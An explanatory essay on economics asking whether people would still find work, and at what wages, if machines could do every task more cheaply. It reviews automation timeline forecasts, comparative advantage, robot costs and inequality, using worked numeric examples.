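# Robotic supremacy: jobs, wages and inequality when machines can do every task more cheaply

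## What "robotic supremacy" means and what the argument claims

Robotic supremacy is the condition in which machines can do every task that people do, at lower cost. The phrase is not an established term in economics. Economists study the same condition as "full automation", or as the economy that would follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do all economically valuable work given enough computing power and hardware. The prospect matters to most households because they live mainly on wages. One argument holds that people would probably still find work, even though a machine that does a person's work for less seems to remove the reason for paying that person. It also holds that the work might pay badly and that much of the gain would go to whoever owns the machines. Inequality may then deserve more concern than mass unemployment.

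The closest established definitions come from a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked about "full automation of labor", which applies the same test to every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. A country could therefore meet these definitions of robotic supremacy while millions of people went on working. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) similarly argues that even if AGI makes it possible to do all work with computers, automating everything is not necessarily efficient.

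### Tasks and jobs

A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a letter or lifting a patient, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, gives the example of radiology. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the job includes twenty-six other tasks, among them comforting a worried patient and planning care with other doctors. In earlier work on 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock found none in which machine learning could do everything. That count predates today's systems, but the distinction between tasks and jobs does not depend on it. Under robotic supremacy, machines can by definition do every task more cheaply than people, so the other tasks in a job no longer prevent machines from doing all of it.

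Forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance of all occupations being automatable until 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues suspect, but aren't sure, that the wording of the questions explains much of the gap. Anyone who says full automation is "decades away" needs to specify whether they mean tasks or occupations.

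### Three meanings of "more cheaply"

In a made-up example, an office cleaner earns $18 an hour and needs about $8 of that for food, rent and other necessities. A machine can now do an hour of the cleaner's work equally well. The effect on the cleaner depends on what "cheaper" means.

On the mildest reading, robotic supremacy means only that a machine can do a job for less than today's wage. If the machine costs $14 an hour to run, the cleaner who now earns $18 can keep the job only by accepting a little under $14, so the prediction is a pay cut. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, by the labour economist Richard Freeman, describes this case, in which a task that becomes cheaper to do by machine eventually shifts to the machine "unless humans take pay cuts".

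In a 2025 post on how full automation would affect wages, Trammell defines full automation as machines being able to produce everything people consume, using inputs that currently cost less than people are currently paid for the same work. Those input prices and wages predate the spread of the machines and could change. Once a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do an hour of skilled work, for example, power plant owners can charge far more for it. Trammell therefore expects full automation to reduce workers' share of output, but leaves open whether wages would rise or fall.

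A harsher reading requires the machine to be cheaper than any wage a person could live on. If it costs $2 an hour, a cleaner who matched that price could not pay for food and rent. On this reading, the cleaner would give up paid cleaning and, if every other job were the same, live on savings, family or the state. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a reason to take this seriously. AGI that fully substitutes for people acts like an enormous increase in the supply of labour. If the number of AGI workers grows much faster than the stock of factories and equipment, each additional worker adds less to output, and wages fall.

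The remaining possibility is that the machine is cheaper only when it has no more valuable use. Using it for one task has an opportunity cost, which is the value of its best alternative use. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a unit of computing power that would produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as a doctor would waste $1,000 an hour, so the human sees the patient despite being one fifth as productive.

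The cleaner's case works the same way. The machine may cost only $2 an hour in power and wear, but if a hospital will pay $40 for that hour, the office must pay $40 too to rent it. The cleaner therefore keeps the job and might even ask for more than $18. This lasts only as long as machines are scarce. If manufacturers can build them faster than new uses appear, the rental price falls towards $2, and the cleaner again cannot earn a living.

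### Absolute and comparative advantage

Smith's example uses a distinction from trade theory. A producer has an absolute advantage over another in making something if it uses fewer resources, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other things than the other does. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who can do everything faster than the apprentice. Any hour the master spends winding yarn is taken from weaving, so the apprentice winds the yarn.

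In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard economist Richard Freeman on the risks of robotization of the economy* (2016), Freeman imagines a robot that is twice as good as a person at driving and 50 percent better at picking blueberries. If the person can make 10 deliveries or pick 10 boxes of blueberries in an hour, the robot can make 20 deliveries or pick 15 boxes. The robot has the absolute advantage in both tasks. But it gives up one and a third deliveries for each box it picks, while the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in picking blueberries.

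If the robot drives and the person picks, together they make 20 deliveries and pick 10 boxes in an hour. If the robot picked those 10 boxes instead, it would need 40 minutes and have 20 left for driving. Even if the person drove for the full hour, the two would make fewer than 17 deliveries in total.

In the same example, the rental price of robots limits what a person can earn. If farmers can rent as many robots as they like for $30 an hour, and each robot picks 15 boxes an hour, a box costs $2 to pick. Nobody will then pay a person more than $20 an hour for picking 10. If the rent drops to $3, the limit drops to $2. In general, if a person produces *h* units an hour and a machine that rents for *r* an hour produces *m*, the wage for that task cannot exceed *r* × *h*/*m*. The person's comparative advantage in berries is the same at either rent. It determines who should do which task, but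 the level of pay depends on the price of machines.

Freeman accepts that comparative advantage would leave work for people but denies that it guarantees them good wages or conditions. Defenders of the principle can accept this. For example, one reader who replied to *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, insists that there will always be productive work for people but concedes that their wages could be arbitrarily low.

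### Unemployment and inequality

Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. Those who stop looking leave the labour force and are no longer included in the unemployment rate. If 95 of 100 adults work and the other 5 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 5 percent. If 20 of the workers then lose their jobs and give up looking, the rate rises only to 6.25 percent (5 out of 80), while the share of adults in work falls from 95 to 75 percent. The cleaner whose rival costs $2 an hour would probably stop looking too, because the pay on offer is below the cleaner's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person will take a job. A prediction of "no mass unemployment" could therefore be correct in the official statistics even if a large part of the population no longer worked for pay.

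Inequality also has several meanings. Wage inequality refers to differences in pay between workers, and wealth inequality to differences in what people own, including shares, property and machines. A third measure, the labour share, is the fraction of income that workers receive as wages and benefits; the rest goes to the owners of capital. Economists for Inclusive Prosperity's *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the American labour share fell from 66 to 58 percent.

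These measures can move separately. If a country's income doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion while total wages rise from $60 billion to $80 billion and the workforce stays the same size, average pay rises by a third but the labour share falls from 60 to 40 percent. Pay may be no more unequal among workers than before, but income as a whole is very likely more unequal, because ownership of capital is far more unequal than income in every country (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2016, *Robots, Growth, and Inequality*).

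### The argument in five premises

Freeman's article for IZA World of Labor states nearly the whole argument, and its title reflects the emphasis on ownership. IPPR's *Ownership and inequality in the robotic age* likewise concludes that, without a change of policy, the most likely result of automation is "not mass joblessness but spiralling inequality". The argument has the following steps.

1. Full automation is probably decades away.
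2. Until then, and perhaps afterwards, people can find work at some wage.
3. That wage may be low.
4. Workers whom machines displace compete for the remaining tasks and push down pay there.
5. The owners of the machines gain.

Therefore inequality may matter more than mass unemployment.

The argument requires premise 2, on finding work, because if people cannot find work at any wage they would accept, joblessness is the main problem whatever happens to inequality. The conclusion also requires at least one source of inequality, and the premises provide two. Low pay and crowding (premises 3 and 4) would widen the gap between workers whom machines can replace and those they cannot, while gains to owners (premise 5) would widen the gap between people who live on wages and people who live on capital.

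The gap between owners and workers can widen even without low wages. Mookherjee and Ray (2021), in *Growth Automation and the Log Run Share*, model an economy in which machines gradually displace human labour while real wages could rise indefinitely, so workers could grow richer and still fall behind owners. Premise 3 therefore matters much more for how much hardship accompanies the inequality than for whether the inequality exists.

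Crowding is the more doubtful source. In the original version of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) describes the intuition that automation squeezes people into a shrinking set of tasks, where the glut of labour drives down wages, but then presents evidence against it. The median American's income, after inflation, was about 50 percent higher in 2022 than in 1974, perhaps because new kinds of work appeared faster than machines took over old ones. Premise 4 holds only if that pattern weakens or reverses.

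*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) raises a difficulty for the argument's separation of pay from jobs. As automation nears completion in its model, total labour income and the number of filled jobs shrink at the same rate. Labour income can then collapse because fewer people have jobs, without a matching collapse of pay in the jobs that remain. On that path, lost work causes the inequality, so it makes little sense to rank one worry above the other.

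Premise 1, on timing, makes premise 2 easier to believe, because people can move to other work while there are still tasks machines can't do. But the conclusion can hold without premise 1. Berg and colleagues built a model in which robots substitute almost perfectly for people. In this model, output per person rises, wages fall in absolute terms, and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital, although everyone who wants a job has one.

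In another version of the model, robots can replace only about half the workforce. Over 50 years, the real wage of the replaceable half falls by 40 percent and its share of national income drops from 35 to 11 percent, while the other half earns more. Inequality grows in both versions, whether full automation is near or far off. However, Berg and colleagues assume full employment by letting wages fall until everyone has work, so their results illustrate what follows from premise 2 but are not evidence for it.

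Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, reaches much the same conclusion from present conditions, without assuming machines that can do everything. Krugman argues that the AI boom holds back demand for labour because data centres absorb investment that would have employed many more people in factories or offices. He expects slower wage growth, a falling labour share and more power for a small class of the very rich, but probably not mass unemployment.

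If full automation did come soon, whether the argument holds would depend on what "cheaper" means. If machines only undercut today's pay, or are scarce enough to be better used elsewhere, people can still find work they could live on, and the case for worrying about inequality stands. But if unlimited numbers of machines can do every task for less than a person needs to survive, premise 2 fails along with premise 1. People without capital would then depend on transfers from those who own it.

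## How far away full automation is

The argument's first premise is that full automation is probably decades away. People who disagree about the timing are often predicting different events. A machine may be able to do a task years before it can be trusted to do so, and employers may take years more to start using it.

### Four thresholds

Suppose an insurance clerk needs 90 minutes to assess a claim. A machine could overtake the clerk in four senses:

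1. It can assess a claim correctly at least once (ability).
2. It does so claim after claim with nobody checking (reliability).
3. It costs less than the clerk, including hardware, energy and the correction of errors (cost).
4. Insurers actually use it (adoption).

Robotic supremacy means that machines have passed the cost threshold for every task. It doesn't require adoption.

AI can do far more desk work than it can do reliably. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the rate will reach 88 to 97 percent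 for most text-based tasks by 2030. Success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", and the sample includes only tasks that suit a language model.

Small error rates matter a great deal when nobody checks the work. If a piece of work has ten steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, and any mistake spoils the result, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. At 88 percent per step, it succeeds 28 percent of the time, and at 97 percent per step, 74 percent of the time.

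A machine can be cheaper than a person before it is reliable. Suppose the clerk earns $40 an hour and takes 90 minutes to process a claim, so each claim costs $60. The machine's attempt costs $3, a colleague spends 15 minutes ($10) checking it, and the clerk redoes the 30 percent that fail. The average cost falls to $31, but each claim still takes 42 minutes of human work. If only 3 percent fail, the cost is just under $15 and the human work just under 18 minutes, most of it checking. Large savings from AI therefore don't show that full automation is close, because employers can save that much while still needing people.

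Results on real office work are similar. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards staff apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. This score measures performance against a marking scheme, not the share of work that was ready to use. Still, AI had failed every task when Epoch's Anson Ho tried earlier to hand over his own job.

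### What AI researchers expected

A series of surveys of AI researchers is a major source of the idea that full automation is decades or even a century away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which drew 352 responses from people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. On average, they gave full automation of labour a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 122 years, or by about 2138.

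Later rounds gave quite different dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50 percent date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, according to Grace and colleagues. The date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, according to AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys. The two surveys were little more than a year apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

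As the previous section noted, the dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that the question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain the gap between the dates, but the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway.

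The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. The 774 people who estimated when all occupations would be automated had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. So they were thinking about the hardest cases just before they gave a date for all occupations.

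The date of full automation can depend heavily on the hardest tasks to automate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5 percent of paid human tasks. The median forecasts gave even odds of reaching 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. Respondents therefore expected the step from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as the step from 21.5 to 90 percent.

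Very distant dates also depend on statistical choices. For the question about all tasks, AI Impacts asked half the respondents when the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked the other half for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

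Suppose a researcher says only that there is a 20 percent chance of full automation within 40 years. If the chance in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, stays the same, the total chance reaches 50 percent after about 124 years. If that yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, the total reaches 50 percent after about 70 years. Both curves fit the researcher's answer, so the choice of curve alone moves the date by about half a century.

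More than 1,000 researchers answered a later round in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026. The researchers' dates for full automation aren't necessarily as far off, since a proof is easy to check and requires no physical work. But the surveys are now better evidence of what researchers used to think than of when full automation will come.

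### The forecasts of late 2026

Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months took between six and 18. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

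Reliability also improved faster than expected. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

Forecasts about the economy were much closer. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Todd and most others also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This record is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to arrive sooner than forecast, but a much weaker reason to expect faster adoption.

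In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away.

In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method produces a better model, which they can test. Machines could therefore try huge numbers of ideas and keep those that work. Patel expects that once machines do the research themselves, they will make many years of progress in a single year, and that AI's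 remaining weaknesses will disappear soon after.

There are signs that AI has begun to speed up AI development. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

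The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove things but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. That is a good answer for work with a clear test of success, which may include most AI research, but many other jobs lack such a test. A school principal or a negotiator may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and can't rerun it many times.

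In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says the idea that today's models could take over all office work is "totally wrong", because they still lack basic learning abilities that a job requires. The forecast therefore depends on automated research supplying those abilities. This is the least tested step in the argument, since nobody has yet seen what fully automated AI research would produce.

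The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Their forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which Patel also uses, so the two sources are not independent. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

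Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil disagrees with the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that it can, and puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent.

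An older argument for long timelines is that AI alone isn't enough to transform an economy. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast episode with Erdil and fellow researcher Tamay Besiroglu, makes a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which took more than extra horsepower. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time, and very capable AI would likewise be one change among many. The episode's title points to the mid-2050s, but Erdil's median for full automation is now 14 years away.

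Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also consider AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), but they expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

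This view mostly concerns adoption, so it need not contradict Patel's forecast. An insurer that could replace its clerks tomorrow would still have to rewrite procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. The small share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 fits this view. But new companies that start with AI have fewer old procedures to change, and could take business from slower rivals. Even if adoption takes decades, robotic supremacy as defined here could arrive before adoption is complete.

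### Physical work

Nearly all the evidence above concerns text, code and mathematics. Full automation also requires machines that can clean a hotel room, repair a pipe in an old house and lift a patient. Robots have long been good at repetitive work in places set up for them, such as welding car bodies on an assembly line, but they are much worse where rooms and objects vary.

The gap between the two kinds of work is still large. In late 2026, AI has already solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but Erdil expects it to take until 2027 for AI to make robots do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, that year.

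One reason is that robots lack training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. No comparable record exists of the movements and forces people use when they handle things, so companies have to create one by operating robots or simulating them. Simulations are cheap but less accurate for soft or slippery objects. Robots working for customers would supply much better data, but few customers want them until they work well.

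Dexterity is a related problem. A person holding a wet glass feels it slip and tightens their grip without thinking. To do the same, a robot needs good sensors, precise fingers and fast control all at once. Mistakes in physical work also do more harm than mistakes at a desk. Software can draft a letter ten times and discard nine versions, but a robot lifting a patient could injure them in a single failed attempt.

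The purchase price can be less than half of what a robot costs per hour. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works 2,000 hours a year for three years, which comes to $5 an hour. Repairs and electricity add $2. If one remote supervisor on $24 an hour looks after four robots, that adds $6, for a total of $13. The office cleaner from the previous section earns $18 an hour. If the robot works at half the cleaner's speed, it needs two hours to do what the cleaner does in one, which raises the cost of that work to $26.

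Under the same assumptions, even a robot that was free to buy would cost $16 for each hour of the cleaner's work. A robot that matched the cleaner's speed and needed no supervisor would cost $7, even at the full price of $30,000. If it could also work three times as many hours a year without wearing out sooner, the cost would fall below $4. These figures are made up, but they show why speed and reliability matter so much. Once robots are good enough to work alone, they could go from too expensive to far cheaper than people within a few years.

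Manufacturers would then have to build the robots. Suppose a country has 50 million manual workers, and its factories make 100,000 suitable robots in the first year. If output doubles every year and no robots wear out, it takes about nine years to make one robot per worker. If output grows by 30 percent a year, which is still very fast for heavy manufacturing, it takes about 19 years. Having each robot work two shifts saves only about one year in the first case and less than three in the second. Until robots are plentiful, their owners can charge much more than the robots cost to run, so the point at which robots become cheaper than workers also depends on how quickly factories build them.

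AI could shorten all of this by designing better robots, writing their control software and planning the factories, so forecasts for physical work depend partly on whether Patel or Erdil is right about automated research. But mines, factories and power lines take time to build even once designed, and physical machines take longer to test than software.

### Where "decades away" still holds

The 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for when machines will be able to do nearly all desk work reliably and more cheaply than people. If the trend that Mertens and colleagues measured continues, models will be able to do most text-based tasks to a basic standard by 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power, now centre on the 2030s for AGI. Erdil's date for automating the whole economy is 2040,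 and desk work should be automated earlier. The late 2020s are possible if automated AI research works as well as Patel expects.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues found in *The AI expectations gap* (2026) that over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of US adults say that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they aren't typical workers, so they could be right about their own jobs and still misjudge other people's.

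Economists' scenarios are also more cautious than Patel's view. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three, and in the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. That scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but even in a future these economists call extreme, people still do a great deal of desk work at the end of the decade.

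Fully automating physical work is still likely to take more than a decade. Robots first have to become fast and reliable in ordinary homes, hospitals and building sites. On the assumptions above, manufacturers would then need another nine to 19 years to build enough of them, so a total of two decades or more would not be surprising. For it to happen much sooner, AI would have to speed up both robotics and the construction of factories.

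Robotic supremacy requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, so its date depends on the tasks that take longest to automate. Erdil's 2040 and the surveyed researchers' 2047 are both plausible dates, and 2116 now looks much too late. A weaker form of the premise therefore holds for the whole economy: full automation is probably more than ten years away, but nobody should be confident that it is several decades away. Office workers may have much less time. If machines take over desk work first, many of the remaining tasks will be physical, and an accountant who loses their job may have neither the skills nor the strength to do them.

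## Why people could still find work beside better machines

The argument's second premise is that people could find work at some wage even if machines did everything better and more cheaply. Its main support is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trading even with one that makes everything more efficiently.

### A trade between a person and a machine

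Suppose there are only two kinds of work, writing reports and giving massages. In an hour, a machine can write 100 reports or give 10 massages, while a person can write 1 report or give 1 massage.

In an hour, the machine can give 10 massages or write 100 reports, while a person can give 1 massage or write 1 report. The machine gives up 10 reports for each massage and a person gives up only 1, so people should give the massages. If the machine gives massages for an hour while ten people write, they produce 10 massages and 10 reports. If they swap, they produce 10 massages and 100 reports. The people and the machine's owner can share the extra 90 reports.

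A masseur will want at least 1 report an hour, because anyone can write that much alone. The machine's owner will pay up to 10, the cost of having the machine do it. If there are more than enough people to meet the demand for massages, competition between them pushes pay down towards 1. If there are too few, machines give the rest, and every massage sells for 10 reports, whether a person or a machine gives it.

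Restrepo expects machines to take part in all essential work, and points out that comparative advantage doesn't rule this out. In Ricardo's example only one side has to specialise, and a large enough producer makes both goods and sets their relative price. If compute (computing capacity, with the machines and energy it needs) keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, leaving an essential task to people alone would hold back the whole economy. For example, if a city with 1,000 masseurs wants 5,000 massages an hour, 400 machines can provide the other 4,000, so the masseurs keep their jobs but share the task with machines.

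Their pay then depends on how good the machines are at massage. Suppose machines improve until they can give 100 massages an hour. A massage then takes a machine as long as a report, just as it does for the person. The person can still do either job, but earns 1 report an hour, a tenth as much as before. If machines could give only 99 massages an hour, the person would still have a comparative advantage in massage, but it would raise their pay only to 1.01 reports an hour.

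Suppose a report and a massage each take a person an hour and sell for $30. Machines then arrive that rent for $300 an hour and work fast enough to produce a report for $3 and a massage for $30. The price of a report falls to $3, but people who switch to massage still earn $30 an hour. When the machines get fast enough to give a massage for $3, the price of a massage and a person's hourly pay both fall to $3.

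If food and rent had also become ten times cheaper, $3 would buy as much of them as $30 used to. But if they still cost $8 for each hour worked, as they did for the office cleaner described earlier, the person would have work but couldn't live on the pay. Comparative advantage secures a trade without guaranteeing a living wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine the number of jobs either.

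### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* is more hopeful. Smith accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every conceivable task, but he still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to today's.

He reasons, as in his example of the doctor and the engineer, that compute will always be finite, so it will go to its most valuable uses and people will do the rest.

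Smith also expects customers to be much richer. If output per person reached $10 million, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Reaching that level from today's American level would take about 26 years at 20 percent annual growth in output per person, and about 50 years at 10 percent. However, rich customers don't pay more than they need to. If a machine offers an equally good massage for $3, a millionaire will pay a person $3 too, unless they prefer a human masseur.

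When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers had taken it as a guarantee. His claim holds only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. Smith names two possible limits, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. He now presents the essay as a case for putting such restrictions into law.

### Whether machines will stay scarce

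The master weaver described earlier needs an apprentice because there is only one master, but companies can copy AI software and build more machines to run it. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, the blogger Steve Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth wouldn't put every spare resource into chip factories. Each factory would soon pay for itself, whereas people need food and housing and produce much less.

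Smith had cited Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that turning energy into compute will remain difficult. Newman replied that companies could still build more of these expensive factories, or more of the previous generation, and Smith agreed. They concluded that there should be plenty of work if natural constraints or governments limit the amount of AI. If neither does, and AI can replace every human skill, much of the population could become destitute unless governments share out the wealth. Newman doubts that a serious natural limit will appear.

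Smith also argues that compute will not become too cheap to matter, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, which keeps raising the value of compute in its best use. Recent prices give this some support. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel notes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although there is now far more compute and the technology is better. The longer history of computing is evidence against Smith's view. Trammell says in the interview that the value of a given amount of computation has halved every 18 months, because people have run out of valuable uses for it that quickly.

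People's pay also depends on how much work a chip does in an hour, not just on its rent, and that output has grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. In the massage example, the machine's rent stayed at $300, yet pay fell by nine tenths because the machine got better at massage.

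Smith's argument therefore holds only if machines improve at other work at least as fast as at the work people still do. If a machine went from 100 reports or 10 massages an hour to 1,000 reports or 100 massages, a masseur could still earn the value of 10 reports per massage. That would still be $30 if demand for reports grew enough to keep their price at $3. But progress may not be this even, because AI companies have good reason to improve machines at whatever work people are still paid to do.

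For the next few years, machines will probably be scarce enough for Smith's argument to matter. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if the agents are based on leading models. Working around the clock at a person's pace, these agents would do the work of roughly 140 million to 720 million people on 40-hour weeks, compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion. But the same chips could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, so this scarcity may not last for decades.

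### Competition for land and energy

People and machines also need some of the same resources. Suppose a massage requires a room, and writing reports doesn't. In the original example, where the machine gives 10 massages an hour, a room that rents for $4 an hour adds 40 cents to the cost of each machine massage, raising the price to $30.40. The person takes an hour to give one massage, so they pay the full $4 in rent and keep $26.40.

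If data centres then bid the rent up to $30 an hour, the price of a massage rises to $33, but the person keeps only $3. The person's pay falls even though the machine hasn't improved, because a person uses ten times as much room for each massage as the machine does.

Smith worries less about AI taking everyone's jobs than about owners of AI, who could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Markets have already diverted resources this way. Cars made city land too valuable for stables, and farming businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve, by taxing the owners of AI or limiting the resources it uses. That may well be right, but people's living standards would then depend on politics rather than comparative advantage.

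Epoch AI thinks the problem would get worse in the long run. Faster innovation could raise wages for many years after AGI arrives, by making better use of land and energy. But innovation has physical limits, and once it slows, each additional machine makes land scarcer. Computer hardware could take up land that would otherwise grow food, so a person's wages might no longer buy enough to eat.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group wouldn't lose, because they could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce everything as they did before. With that option, their total pay in the wider economy shouldn't fall below its old level. He acknowledges that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. But he adds that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that the combined income of workers and landowners would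 rise in any case.

In the massage example, a masseur who owns the room ends up with $33 an hour after its rent goes up, slightly more than before, while one who rents it is left with $3.

### The cost of hiring a person

Employers also have to find workers, supervise them and correct their mistakes. If this costs $4 a massage, and the room is free, a person whose massage sells for $30 can still earn $26. But once faster machines cut the price to $3, no employer would hire that person, even for no pay.

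Machine supervisors wouldn't necessarily solve this. At $300 an hour, 36 seconds of machine time costs $3, which is all the person's work is worth. The scarcity of machines keeps human work valuable, but it also makes it expensive to have a machine check that work.

Patel expects such costs to grow as companies organise production around AI. The systems might run thousands of times faster than human thought and exchange information in a form that people can't read. Trammell agrees, and relates the problem to "O-ring" models of production, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In these models, one poor component can ruin the whole product.

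At present, if AI can do nine tenths of a job but does it less well than a person, a company may keep the person for the whole job. Once AI does the work better, the company could remove people from the last tenth too, because they would lower the quality or speed of the rest.

This is the most direct threat to the second premise, since it could leave people without work at any wage. It applies mainly to work that many workers and machines do together, such as running a factory or developing software. A slow masseur, by contrast, delays only the client. People could also sell simple services directly to each other, with no employer to supervise them. The second premise is therefore more likely to hold for haircuts and massages than for most office jobs, where one person's work feeds into another's.

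### Work that customers want a person to do

So far, the clients haven't cared who gives the massage. If they would pay $20 extra for a human masseur, the masseur could charge up to $23 even when a machine massage costs $3. The masseur would be selling something a machine can't supply, so the job would be an exception to robotic supremacy and wouldn't depend on machines being scarce.

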